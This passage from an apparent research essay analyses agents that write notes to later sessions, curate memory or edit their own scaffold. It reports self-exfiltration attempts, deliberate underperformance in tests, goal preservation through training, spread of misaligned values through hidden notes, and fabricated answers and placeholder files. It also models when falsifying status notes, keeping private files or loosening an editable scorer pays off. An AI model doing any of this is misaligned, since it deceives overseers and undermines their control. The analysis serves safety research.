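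According to a passage from the same system card quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, once Claude Opus 4 believed it had begun a viable attempt to copy itself out of Anthropic's servers, it generally continued. Anthropic attributed this to excessive deference to the user, who in these cases was a past instance of the model. If that explanation is right, a later session may pursue an inherited goal because the text looks like an instruction, without valuing the goal independently.

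Later reports provide less direct evidence. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 sometimes deliberately underperformed in tests so that its developers would not remove capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. The model was protecting its ability to pursue the goal rather than a written copy of the goal. Goals stated in the system prompt also significantly affected how much it deceived, so such tests may reveal more about how a model follows a strong instruction than about which goals it pursues without one.

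Good behaviour in recent tests is also harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an analysis of the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, points out that in 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic measured a link between the model's awareness of being tested and a concrete choice it made. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32%. The card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. If a model writes fewer notes to later instances when it suspects a test, an audit that finds no notes is weaker evidence that it would write none in ordinary use.

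A model can also reason about its future versions without a prompt that invites it. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, reviewed transcripts from Apollo Research's standard tests of the language model GLM-5.3. The tests did not mention training or future models, but the model sometimes reasoned that training could reinforce a misaligned action it took now and make similar actions more likely later. It took this into account when deciding what to do.

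Here, the model's actions affect its later actions through training, which updates its weights, rather than through a file. An agent that writes a file chooses the text, but in reinforcement learning the developer's reward determines which actions training strengthens. The model can therefore influence its successor only through behaviour that the reward then favours or penalises. The model's reasoning still resembles that of a TI-considering agent, because it considers how a present choice will change the policy behind later choices.

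GLM-5.3 seemed to regard the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers intended. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with misaligned goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and so keep those goals. Their best guess is that the reasoning grew out of "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how an environment will test or reward it. OpenAI reports that by the end of one type of reinforcement learning, metagaming had become so elaborate in some scenarios that it was hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training. A motive in a scratchpad may have little effect on the decision, as the blackmail experiments of Macar and colleagues showed. Researchers would have to remove these thoughts and see whether GLM-5.3's actions change to find out how much the thoughts affect them.

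### How values might spread through shared memory

The central argument of Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* is that a goal that appears in only a few sessions could become common if those sessions write notes that persuade others. Only sessions that want long-term influence have a reason to make later sessions share their values, so notes promoting influence-seeking values may accumulate.

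In the article's example, an AI sometimes dislikes how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems. It usually responds in some trivial way, but occasionally it writes a prominent note about it in a memory that people can't read. Later instances read the note, and some add to it. Eventually the concern becomes strong enough to motivate them to secretly corrupt the training data of future models.

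A simple model shows what the argument depends on. Let $w$ be the chance that a session with the value writes a note promoting it, $n$ the number of later sessions that read the note, and $q$ the chance that a reader adopts the value. Each session with the value then passes it on to an average of $b = wnq$ others. If those sessions write notes at the same rate, and $b$ is below 1, every session that acquires the value unaided leads to an expected total of

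$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-b}$$

sessions with the value, counting itself. The table uses invented figures of $w = 0.1$ and $q = 0.02$.

| Sessions that read each note | Average number that adopt the value, $b$ | Expected total per unaided case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 400 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | No limit until most readers already share the value |

In this model, a value barely spreads through a memory that one person's agent reads a few times, but the same behaviour in a widely shared memory could spread it to most sessions. Testing fresh copies of the AI model would not reveal the difference, because the test measures only how often the value appears unaided. Redwood Research adds that even a developer who builds an artificial memory of realistic size may be unable to reproduce the long chain of writes that determines which notes survive.

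The argument works only if writers care about what later sessions will value. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to write a note to influence those values, so its $w$ would be close to zero unless it wrote one by accident. The argument also works only if a note can change its reader's goals. A realistic reader would not adopt a new goal because a note recommends it, for the same reason that it would not rewrite its own goal file. Language models are less consistent. In Nakayashiki's tool-choice test, some followed misleading lessons and others never did, but choosing a tool is very different from adopting a value, so we can't estimate $q$ from this test.

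Redwood Research itself calls the risk speculative. It had seen no clear example and did not know whether values would spread through a memory bank, shared files and conversations, or continued training. The hidden notes from Claude Opus 4 show at most that a model under suggestive prompts will write such a note, not that later sessions adopt the value and pass it on. Ordinary checks on memory might slow the spread, but a check designed for facts would not stop it. An agent that compares its notes with the code, as GitHub's Copilot is supposed to do, can discover that a function no longer exists, but it can't use the code to refute a claim about what it should care about.

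In April 2025, Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory, and thought that agents were still too unreliable to do so. Coding agents now routinely write their own notes, which removes one reason to regard the problem as distant. Herd told a commenter that an agent that reasons and remembers its conclusions could reach many different final values, and that predicting which is "really hard". Parts of the process are measurable today. Redwood Research suggests building artificial memories that contain such notes and testing how readily the notes spread. Researchers could estimate $q$ by running a frozen model on these memories, and $w$ by counting how often sessions that adopt the value write notes.

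## Agents that write their own future observations

An agent can score well without doing the work, even if it never changes its goal, when it controls the evidence that determines its score. A coding agent with a notes file often has some of this control, because a later session, and sometimes a grader, will read its notes as a report about the world.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies such control with a thought experiment. Everything an agent observes first passes through a device called the delusion box, which the agent can program. The agent's action at each step has two parts, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$. The part $a^e_t$ acts on the environment behind the box. The part $d_t$ is a program that turns the environment's output $o^e_t$ into what the agent observes,

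$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

At first, the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to be fairly sure of it. They compare four ideal planners with unlimited computing power.

| Agent | What it gets utility from | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward, which is part of each observation | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum |
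| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached its goal | Yes, if faking them is quicker than reaching the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correctly predicting its next observation | Yes, to produce a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Not consistently, because its own fakes teach it nothing about the environment behind the box |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let $P$ be its probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ its average reward without the box, where no reward exceeds 1. Trying to use the box is worth at least $P$ per step, and leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent therefore uses the box once

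$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

If it earns an average of 0.6 by honest work, it needs to be only 71% sure. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, not full proofs.

Of the three agents that use the box, only the reinforcement-learning agent can still observe the world while using it, because it can replace the reward and leave the rest of each observation intact. The other two have to replace the observations themselves.

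In the second half of the paper, the environment can also change the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. The reinforcement-learning agent already gets the maximum reward from the box, so all it can lose is the ability to keep using the box.

### A status note that a grader reads

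In the two-session diagram, the write $W_1$ corresponds to the delusion box's program, and session 2's context corresponds to the observation. The match is only partial, because a delusion box can change everything the agent observes, whereas a note changes only the retrieved text $R_2$. Session 2 still receives $O_2$ from the world and can rerun a test. An agent that cares about the state of the code also gains nothing from a false note by itself if its later session responds well to accurate notes. This does not hold if the later session is fallible, as the shipping example showed. The danger is greater when a grader or an automatic self-check reads the store, because the write then sets both a later observation and a later reward.

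In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues analyse this as tampering with the input to the reward function. They write the observation as $O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t)$, where $S_t$ contains the task-relevant features and $\Theta^O_t$ describes how those features appear in the observation. An agent tampers with the input if it changes this relationship beyond the range the designers intended. In one version of their grid of rocks and diamonds, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward, $R_t$, by filling its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area. The path $A_1 \rightarrow \Theta^O_2 \rightarrow O_2 \rightarrow R_2$ admits an incentive to do this. Unlike the goal file in the previous section, the reward function stays the same.

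A status note is meant to read "repaired" exactly when the repair worked. Suppose session 1 attempts a repair that succeeds with probability 0.6, then learns whether it worked. A grader gives a reward of 1 if the note reads "repaired". Session 2 uses the note to decide whether to build on the repair or redo it, and its work is worth $v$ if the note is true. If the note always reads "repaired", session 2 builds on a broken repair 40% of the time and achieves nothing when it does, so its work is worth $0.6v$ on average. Session 1 maximises the sum of the grader's reward and the value of session 2's work.

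| What session 1 does | Total payoff | If $v = 0.5$ | If $v = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an honest note | $0.6 + v$ | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Always writes "repaired" | $1 + 0.6v$ | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Always writes "repaired", but puts the truth in a private file | $1 + v$ | 1.5 | 3 |

With one file, falsifying the note pays only when $v$ is below 1. The success rate doesn't affect this threshold. For a repair that succeeds with probability $p$, the gain from falsifying is

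$$(1 + pv) - (p + v) = (1 - p)(1 - v).$$

A less reliable repair makes the gain or loss from falsifying the note larger but doesn't change its sign. In the last session of a project, no later session needs the note, so $v = 0$ and the agent always gains by falsifying it.

If session 2 can read a private file that the grader doesn't, the agent gains by falsifying what the grader reads, whatever $v$ is. Everitt and colleagues argue more generally that an agent that shares its observations with the reward function has some reason to keep them accurate, because it needs the information too. That reason disappears if the agent and the reward function read different things.

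The agent may not need a second file. If the grader only searches for the word "repaired", the agent can write "repaired" in session 1 after a success and "repaired, but run the tests again" after a failure. Both notes score 1, and the agent can tell them apart in session 2.

Easy tests have a similar effect. Suppose session 2 knows that the note is worthless but can test the repair itself at a penalty of $c$. It then loses only $c$ or $0.4v$, whichever is smaller, while the false note still gains 0.4 from the grader. With $v = 2$ and $c = 0.1$, falsifying yields 2.9 and honesty 2.6. Because the test protects session 2's work, session 1 no longer has a reason to be honest.

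Current agents sometimes give graders answers without doing the work to reach them. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) assessed runs on 97 tasks and found that Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models did this in about one run in eight, and OpenAI's GPT-Sol did it in half. Most of these cases were fabrications, in which the agent submitted a value that matched the reference answer but did not appear in anything it had run or read.

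A case in *Tmax* (2026) is closer to the false status note. TMAX-9B, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work at a command line, accidentally deleted the financial documents it was supposed to process. It then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the table of invoices by hand, acknowledging in its reasoning that the originals were gone. The attempt scored 0. Neither study tested whether agents falsify less when a later session depends on the truth, as the example predicts for a single file. An experiment could vary $v$ by changing how much of the later work depends on the note.

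A self-check can also reward unintentional errors in an agent's memory. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), agents graded their own answers to questions without seeing the correct ones, and stored the answers with their grades. GPT-5.4 approved 41% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4-mini 54% and Claude Haiku 4.5 31%. If GPT-5.4 answered 60% of questions correctly and approved all of those answers, only 79% of its approved memories would be right. When the store favoured memories with high grades, agents tended to reuse wrong answers more often the more they had overrated them.

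### Taking one's own output for evidence

An agent can also mislead itself with notes it wrote honestly if it reads them as though someone better informed had written them.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the error with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. A model learns from records of an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened the right box. In those records, the expert's choice reveals the prize's location. The model then has to choose without being told where the prize is, and it picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own choice as evidence, as it would the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, although the correct probability is still 0.5.

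The cure is to treat one's own actions as interventions, meaning choices set from outside and not caused by the hidden fact. Let $\theta$ be the prize's location, $a$ the choice and $o$ what the agent then sees. The two ways of updating are

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(\theta \mid a, o) &\propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a), \\
P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) &\propto P(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a).
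\end{aligned}
$$

The second line leaves out $P(a \mid \theta)$, which describes how the expert's knowledge determined the choice. The agent still learns from the results of its actions. If it opens the box and finds a frog, it can infer that the prize is in the other box.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice between five slot machines, one better than the rest. They ran each agent three times for 20 rounds. The agent that treated its past choices as evidence mostly played a wrong machine in two of its three runs, whereas the agent that treated them as interventions found the best machine in all three. These few runs only illustrate how a first guess can perpetuate itself.

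Language models are prone to treating their own unchecked notes as evidence because they learn from text whose writers usually had grounds for what they wrote. When an engineer's log says "the server is fixed", that is evidence that the server works, because the engineer probably checked. A model that reads the same words in its own notes may give them the same weight, even if it never checked the server.

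Suppose session 1 thinks it equally likely that a server is fixed or broken. It runs a test whose output is four times as likely if the server is fixed, so its probability rises to $4/5 = 0.80$. It saves the output and adds a note, "the server is fixed". Session 2 reads both and counts the note as a second test of equal strength. The odds are now 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. If session 2 adds a similar note of its own, session 3 could reach odds of 64 to 1, or 0.98. Nobody has run another test. Given the output $E$, session 1 would have written the same note $N$ whether or not the server was really fixed, so the correct probability is

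$$P(\text{fixed} \mid E, \mathrm{do}(N)) = P(\text{fixed} \mid E) = 0.80.$$

If session 2 has the note but not the test output, and no other evidence, treating the note as an intervention would return its probability to 0.5 and waste the test. The rule in *Shaking the foundations* for choosing the next action, $P(A_{t+1} \mid \mathrm{do}(a_{1:t}), o_{1:t})$, assumes that the agent still has all its past observations $o_{1:t}$, but a fresh session has only those that the store preserved. It should therefore give the note the weight of the evidence behind it, 4 to 1, and count that evidence once however many notes repeat it. It can do this if the note records the evidence, such as "one test passed in session 1", but not if it records only the conclusion, such as "the server is fixed".

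Training can teach the distinction. In the method Ortega and colleagues propose, the model acts, and an expert then shows what they would have done in the same situation. The training penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability, not for the action it took. The method requires an expert who can respond to the model's mistakes. Recordings of experts are not always enough, because they may leave out the experts' reasons.

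Labelling stored memories is an easier option, but it only helps if models use the labels. Woolford and Suzuki saw an agent write "I confirmed earlier" about a claim that came only from the program that had summarised its context. Their compaction method labels what the agent said separately from what it verified, and agents using it were more likely to mark inherited claims as needing a check. But in *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), agents followed confidently worded memories whatever their source, and ignored tags that described a memory's status. Telling them to distrust their memories did not restore good judgement. The paper recommends preserving any doubt in the original wording when recording a memory, so that "someone said the server might be fixed" does not become "the server is fixed".

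Models can't reliably recognise their own words without such help. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were better at identifying the source of words they had generated than of words they hadn't, but that this advantage reversed when the test came later in a long conversation.

### Rewriting and repetition

Many memory systems ask a model to turn its experience into general lessons and to revise those lessons after each task. The model then writes every new version from text that it partly wrote itself. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved without any memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions to those same puzzles,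 updating its memory after each one. With these lessons in its context, its accuracy fell from 100% to 54%, so it failed about 46% of puzzles it had previously solved. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share that failed, but its results show that this was the share still solved.)

When GPT-5.4 instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions in a single pass, it still solved every puzzle, so luck on the first attempt probably doesn't fully explain the fall. Across ten runs on a larger set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten rounds.

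Zhang and colleagues then restricted what the model could see or do during each update:

| How GPT-5.4 updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| It could rewrite earlier lessons | 43.2% |
| It could only add lessons, and saw the earlier ones | 50.0% |
| It could add or delete lessons but not edit them | 64.0% |
| It could only add lessons, and did not see the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| It kept the original records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

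The paper calls rewriting in place the most damaging step, but judging from the table, the influence of earlier lessons seems to me at least as damaging. Forbidding rewriting raised accuracy by 6.8 points while the model could still see those lessons, and hiding them raised it by another 20 points. We would expect this if the model treated its earlier lessons as established facts, but the old lessons might also have distorted new ones in other ways, such as by prompting the model to merge unrelated puzzles.

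Zhang's web page of the same title describes each update as a sample of plausible text that the next update treats as ground truth. In one example, a lesson about recolouring the largest object originally specified size as the property to compare. After 50 rounds, it mentioned only "a derived per-object numeric attribute". Small losses are enough to cause this. If each rewrite has a 98% chance of preserving a detail, the detail has only a 36% chance of surviving 50 rewrites.

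An agent can do better with memories it has rewritten than with no memory. When Zhang and colleagues let a coding agent manage its own memory over 400 steps, Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 40% without memory to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48%, still above its score without memory. GPT-5.5 started at 78%, peaked at 80% and ended at 68%.

Repetition across sessions or agents can create false confidence even when nothing is rewritten. Five agents that report the same thing may have discovered it independently, or they may all have read the same outdated note. In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) studied when a system should turn such reports into lasting memories. In a synthetic test, 59.7% of the claims stored by a rule that counted repetitions should not have been stored. Their method, GovMem, reduced the figure to 4.0%. It groups reports that share a source, prompt or tool,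 looks for evidence against each claim, and sends doubtful claims to a person.

On 120 claims from the project's own records, a similar check for dependence reduced the share of bad memories from 37.1% under a simpler rule to 3.2%, but people had to review 69% of the claims. Sending reviewers every claim that lacked independent support did almost as well, at 3.3%, and they had to review only 49%. Five of the seven claims in which an agent had merely echoed itself were unfit to store, compared with seven of the 46 claims with independent support. These numbers are small, but the difference is in the direction expected from the server example.

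Signs of verification can mislead as well. Qi and colleagues selected 133 important or suspicious claims from public records of coding agents and had people judge them. None was safe to store automatically. The 11 that had passed an earlier check for verification all failed, mostly because the supposed evidence was routine output from testing software. Because of how the claims were selected, the result is weak evidence about ordinary notes, but it shows that a mention of tests in a record may be no evidence for the claim beside it.

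### Rewarding beliefs that are stored as text

The first three agents use the delusion box because their utility depends on their observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes computing utility from the agent's model of the world, which the agent infers from its whole history of actions and observations. In one example, a variable that the agent can observe directly keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it predicts the next value correctly. If it watches the variable, it can predict three steps out of four with certainty and guess the other, for an average of 0.875. If it fakes its observations, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5, so it doesn't use the box.

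The agent avoids the box because it needs accurate observations to do well. Hibbard notes that this reason no longer applies in a deterministic world once the agent has learned an accurate model, since it can then predict everything without further observations. He demonstrates the approach in two examples but does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

Everitt and colleagues analyse the same idea as a reward $R(B_t)$ that depends on the agent's belief state $B_t$. They conclude that a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to tamper with the model that produces its beliefs if the reward function is fixed and the model is private in the sense already described for goals. A TI-considering agent may want to preserve that model. The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly, or the agent could gain by entering a belief state that the function misinterprets.

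Hibbard's proposal may not work for an agent that relies on a notes file. In his version, the agent's history includes its own use of the box, so it knows that the fake observations are fake. But an agent starting a new session doesn't remember writing a false note in an earlier one. If its belief about the repair depends only on the file's contents, the agent can set that belief directly in session 1, and the path $W_1 \rightarrow M_2 \rightarrow B_2 \rightarrow R_2$ is open again.

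Changing the grader in the repair example shows the difference this makes. The grader now gives a reward equal to the probability session 2 assigns to the repair having worked.

| How session 2 reads the note | Honest note | Note always says "repaired" |
|---|---|---|
| Believes it | $0.6 + v$ | $1 + 0.6v$ |
| Knows how session 1 writes notes | $0.6 + v$ | $0.6 + 0.6v$ |

If session 2 believes the note, the payoffs are the same as with the original grader. If it knows session 1's habits and updates correctly, it learns nothing from a note that always says "repaired", and its probability stays at 0.6. In fact, no way of writing notes can raise its average probability, because

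$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{repaired} \mid N)\big] = P(\text{repaired}) = 0.6.$$

Falsifying then loses $0.4v$ and gains nothing. A private file doesn't help either, as long as the grader uses session 2's full belief, including what it learned from that file.

The protection also depends on how the grader converts beliefs into reward. Suppose it gives a reward of 1 whenever session 2's probability is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. An honest report of failure lowers the probability to 0 and gets no reward, while a blank note leaves it at 0.6 and gets a reward of 1. When $v$ is below 1, session 1 does best by leaving every note blank. It writes nothing false, but it has the same incentive as before to keep session 2 ignorant.

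A session that only reads the file may be unable to learn session 1's habits, or even tell whether session 1 wrote the text. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring study agents whose memory is part of the environment, which can replace it at any step. An agent can prove that a remembered history is false if it contains an action the agent would not have taken. The environment can still forge histories that pass this test, for example by deleting the second half of a recent stretch and changing one observation. Orseau and Ring argue that some environments can deceive reinforcement-learning and prediction-seeking agents in this way without limit, even if the agents have a reliable clock.

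The test is even weaker for a language model, because its outputs vary at random and it might have written almost any fluent note. Orseau and Ring leave open how an agent with a random policy could check its history. A model that finds a note reading "all tests passed" may therefore need to rerun the tests or consult a log that earlier sessions could not edit.

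## Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

A note changes what a later session reads, but an edit to the scaffold can also change which commands that session can give, how much of their output it sees, what it retrieves and how a program scores its work. In the two-session diagram, the scaffold was fixed and built $C_2$ in the same way whatever session 1 did. If session 1 can rewrite the scaffold, the diagram needs a node for it.

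### What an edit can do that a note cannot

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, divide a scaffold into four editable parts. The example edits below come from their experiment.

| Part of the scaffold | Example of an edit | What changes in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Context and state | Shorten tool outputs more than two turns old | What $C_2$ contains |
| Agent control | Raise the limit on turns from 12 to 18 | How many decisions there are |
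| Action interface | Add a way to view part of a file | Which actions exist |
| Verification and recovery | Block the agent from finishing until it has run a test | When the run can end |

The experiment also compared written rules with code. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with frozen weights, fixed bugs using a 142-line scaffold, and a second Gemini model proposed improvements. When the second model could write only a file of rules, its first rule was never to finish with an empty or untested change, yet the share of runs that did so on an unfamiliar code repository rose from 15% to 30%. When the second model could edit the scaffold's code, it added a check that blocked such exits, and the share fell to zero.

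| What the second model could change | Tasks solved, out of 40 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 114,800 |
| A file of rules | 1 | 60,500 |
| All the code at once, with no test of the edits | 17 | 451,600 |
| One part at a time, keeping only edits that passed a test | 16 | 46,700 |

The original scaffold was a weak starting point, since most runs used up all 12 turns rereading large files. The comparison between rules and code is still informative, because a model can fail to follow a rule but can't skip a check that the scaffold executes.

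### A variable that switches links on and off

Suppose the working test server changes at random before every session. A status page shows which one works, but no command in the scaffold can reach the page. Session 2 now succeeds half the time, whether or not session 1 left a note that the north server works. If session 1 instead adds a command that fetches the page, every later session can succeed. Over ten such sessions, the edit raises the expected number of successes from 5 to 10.

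An ordinary diagram can't represent this choice, because the information link from the page to the later decision is either there or missing from the start. We can add a scaffold variable $H_2$, the scaffold as session 2 finds it, with an arrow from $W_1$. One component of $H_2$ is a switch $h_X$ for the status page $X$. Session 2 receives a gated copy of the page:

$$\tilde X = \begin{cases} X & \text{if } h_X = 1, \\ \text{blank} & \text{if } h_X = 0. \end{cases}$$

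Both $X$ and $H_2$ have arrows into $\tilde X$, which feeds the context $C_2$. When the switch is off, $\tilde X$ is constant, so it can't inform any choice. The value of information, which earlier compared two diagrams, now measures what session 1 can gain from an edit. Here it is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ per session.

The same method covers the other changes. For tools, we list every command that any version of the scaffold might offer, and let a missing command return only an error. For the control loop, we draw the largest number of decisions that any version allows and give the unused ones no effect. The factors for session 2 become

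$$P(c_2 \mid o_2, m_2, h_2)\;\pi_2(a_2 \mid c_2)\;P(s_3 \mid s_2, a_2, h_2).$$

The model's own rule $\pi_2$ does not contain $h_2$, because the model learns about the scaffold only through its context. If an edit silently cuts error messages from long outputs, the model in session 2 can't distinguish the output of a clean run from the shortened output of a failed one.

The switches make the model much larger. A node with $n$ two-valued causes needs a probability table with $2^n$ rows. Adding a switch for each cause raises this to $4^n$, although at most $3^n$ of those rows can be distinct, since each cause is either off or on with one of two values. With five causes, the table grows from 32 rows to 1,024, of which at most 243 can be distinct.

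The graph also becomes less informative because it must contain every arrow that some edit could create, so the path test finds possible incentives almost everywhere. We can get more useful answers by fixing $H_2$ at one setting, deleting the arrows it switches off and applying the usual tests to the remaining graph. Ten on/off switches give 1,024 such graphs, though an agent normally chooses among a few candidate edits. If an edit can reverse the order of two steps, the combined graph will contain a cycle unless each step has its own time index. The switches also can't represent a tool that the modeller didn't think of.

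The alternative is to make the whole program the value of a single node. Shah and Kathrotia do this, writing the record of a run on task $x$ as $\tau \sim P(\cdot \mid x; M_\theta, h)$, where $M_\theta$ is the frozen model and $h$ the scaffold. This covers any code an agent might write, but hides every path inside the run. A sensible compromise is to use one node for most of the code and separate switches for the few links under study. If the agent edits its tools during a task, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that Live-SWE-Agent does, the graph needs a new copy of the scaffold node $H$ for each call to the model.

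### The Darwin Gödel Machine

An early system of this kind was the Self-Taught Optimizer (2023), in which a language model wrote programs and also revised the program that directed this work. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used a test in place of the proof that the Gödel machine requires before each rewrite. Their system, the DGM, began with one coding agent that had a frozen model and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. It then repeated four steps 80 times:

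1. **Propose.** The search picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. A fixed procedure prompts a model to study the parent's test logs and suggest one new feature.
2. **Run.** The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, and the new agent attempts 10 coding tasks.
3. **Score.** Agents that pass this stage attempt more tasks, up to 200 for the most promising.
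4. **Keep or discard.** The archive keeps every new agent that can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

In the run on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, only 51% of the new agents could still edit code. An edit can therefore disable an agent's ability to make further edits.

The best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Useful edits let the agent replace exact strings instead of whole files and make several attempts before choosing one. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench also raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model the search had not used, from 19% to 59.5%.

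| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

### Agentic Context Engineering

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE, a system in which a model can edit only the text in its context. The team is different from the one behind the DGM. ACE maintains a "playbook" of short entries, such as strategies and common mistakes. The model first attempts a task with the current playbook. It then reviews the attempt for lessons in a second role, and turns them into new entries in a third. Ordinary code merges these entries into the playbook. Each entry has counts of how often the model has marked it as helpful or harmful.

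ACE adds entries to its playbook instead of rewriting it, because a full rewrite can delete most of the contents. In one test of an earlier method, the context held 18,282 tokens after 60 updates, and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the context to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no added context.

ACE keeps edits without first testing them, unlike the DGM and GEPA (the prompt-rewriting method described earlier). The table gives average scores for DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps, and on two sets of financial questions.

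| Method | AppWorld | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 42.4 | 69.1 |
| GEPA, with correct answers during learning | 46.4 | 72.5 |
| ACE, with correct answers during learning | 59.4 | 81.9 |
| ACE, without correct answers | 57.2 | 77.1 |

ACE loses little on AppWorld without the correct answers because the agent can still see whether its code ran. Finance questions provide no such signal. When ACE learned during the test without the correct answers, it labelled terms in financial documents with 67.3% accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the fixed prompt.

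### Editing the editor

The DGM uses a fixed procedure, written for coding, to suggest features. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. Each agent in its system, DGM-Hyperagents, is a single program with one part that solves tasks and another that edits the whole program, including itself. The editing part receives the code, the earlier test results and the number of rounds left. The system keeps the DGM's archive and its cycle of editing and testing. In the main experiments, the agents can't edit the tests or the rule for picking parents.

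The researchers ran each method five times on two tasks at once, predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. The table gives median scores on new test tasks.

| Method | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Solution built by people | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| DGM, as designed for coding | 0.00 | 0.00 |
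| DGM, adapted to these tasks by hand | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| DGM-Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| DGM-Hyperagents with a fixed editing part | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| DGM-Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper decisions because its answers had the wrong format, so some of the improvement came from learning the format. The new system's advantage over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant. On coding, it did about as well as the original DGM, improving from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark.

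The researchers then moved evolved agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad math problems, and held the editing part fixed for 50 rounds. The best score rose by 0.62 when they transferred only the editing part and by 0.10 when they transferred only the task-solving part. Some of these agents had given themselves a lasting memory of which versions had worked and why. In the diagram, such an edit creates a memory store that the original scaffold lacked.

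*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) similarly changes ACE by letting the procedure that writes the context evolve. The resulting method reached higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer trial runs.

### Where the evaluator sits

Let $Y$ be the score that decides whether an edit survives. If the scoring program and everything it reads lie beyond the agent's control, apart from the work itself, the edit can reach the score only through performance:

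$$W_1 \rightarrow H_2 \rightarrow A_2 \rightarrow S_3 \rightarrow Y.$$

A new tool may also act through the direct arrow $H_2 \rightarrow S_3$, but the score still depends on the finished work. If the scoring program is part of the editable code, the diagram gains the arrow $H_2 \rightarrow Y$, and an edit can raise the score without changing the work.

Suppose a scaffold solves half its tasks. One edit would raise this to 60%. Another leaves performance unchanged but makes the scoring program accept a share $e$ of the failures, for a measured score of $0.5 + 0.5e$. The second edit wins whenever $e$ exceeds 0.2. In general, an edit that loosens the score beats one that raises the true success rate from $p$ to $p'$ when

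$$e > \frac{p' - p}{1 - p}.$$

A better scaffold fails less often, which leaves fewer failures that could be misreported as successes. Loosening the score therefore raises the reported success rate more than a real improvement of 10 percentage points does at $e > 0.2$ when $p = 0.5$, but only at $e > 0.5$ when $p = 0.8$.

| System | What the agent can edit | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| DGM | Its prompts, tools and workflow | Tests, archive, choice of parents and procedure for suggesting features |
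| ACE | The playbook | Tests and the code that merges entries |
| DGM-Hyperagents | Its prompts, tools and workflow, and the editing procedure | Tests, archive and, in the main experiments, choice of parents |

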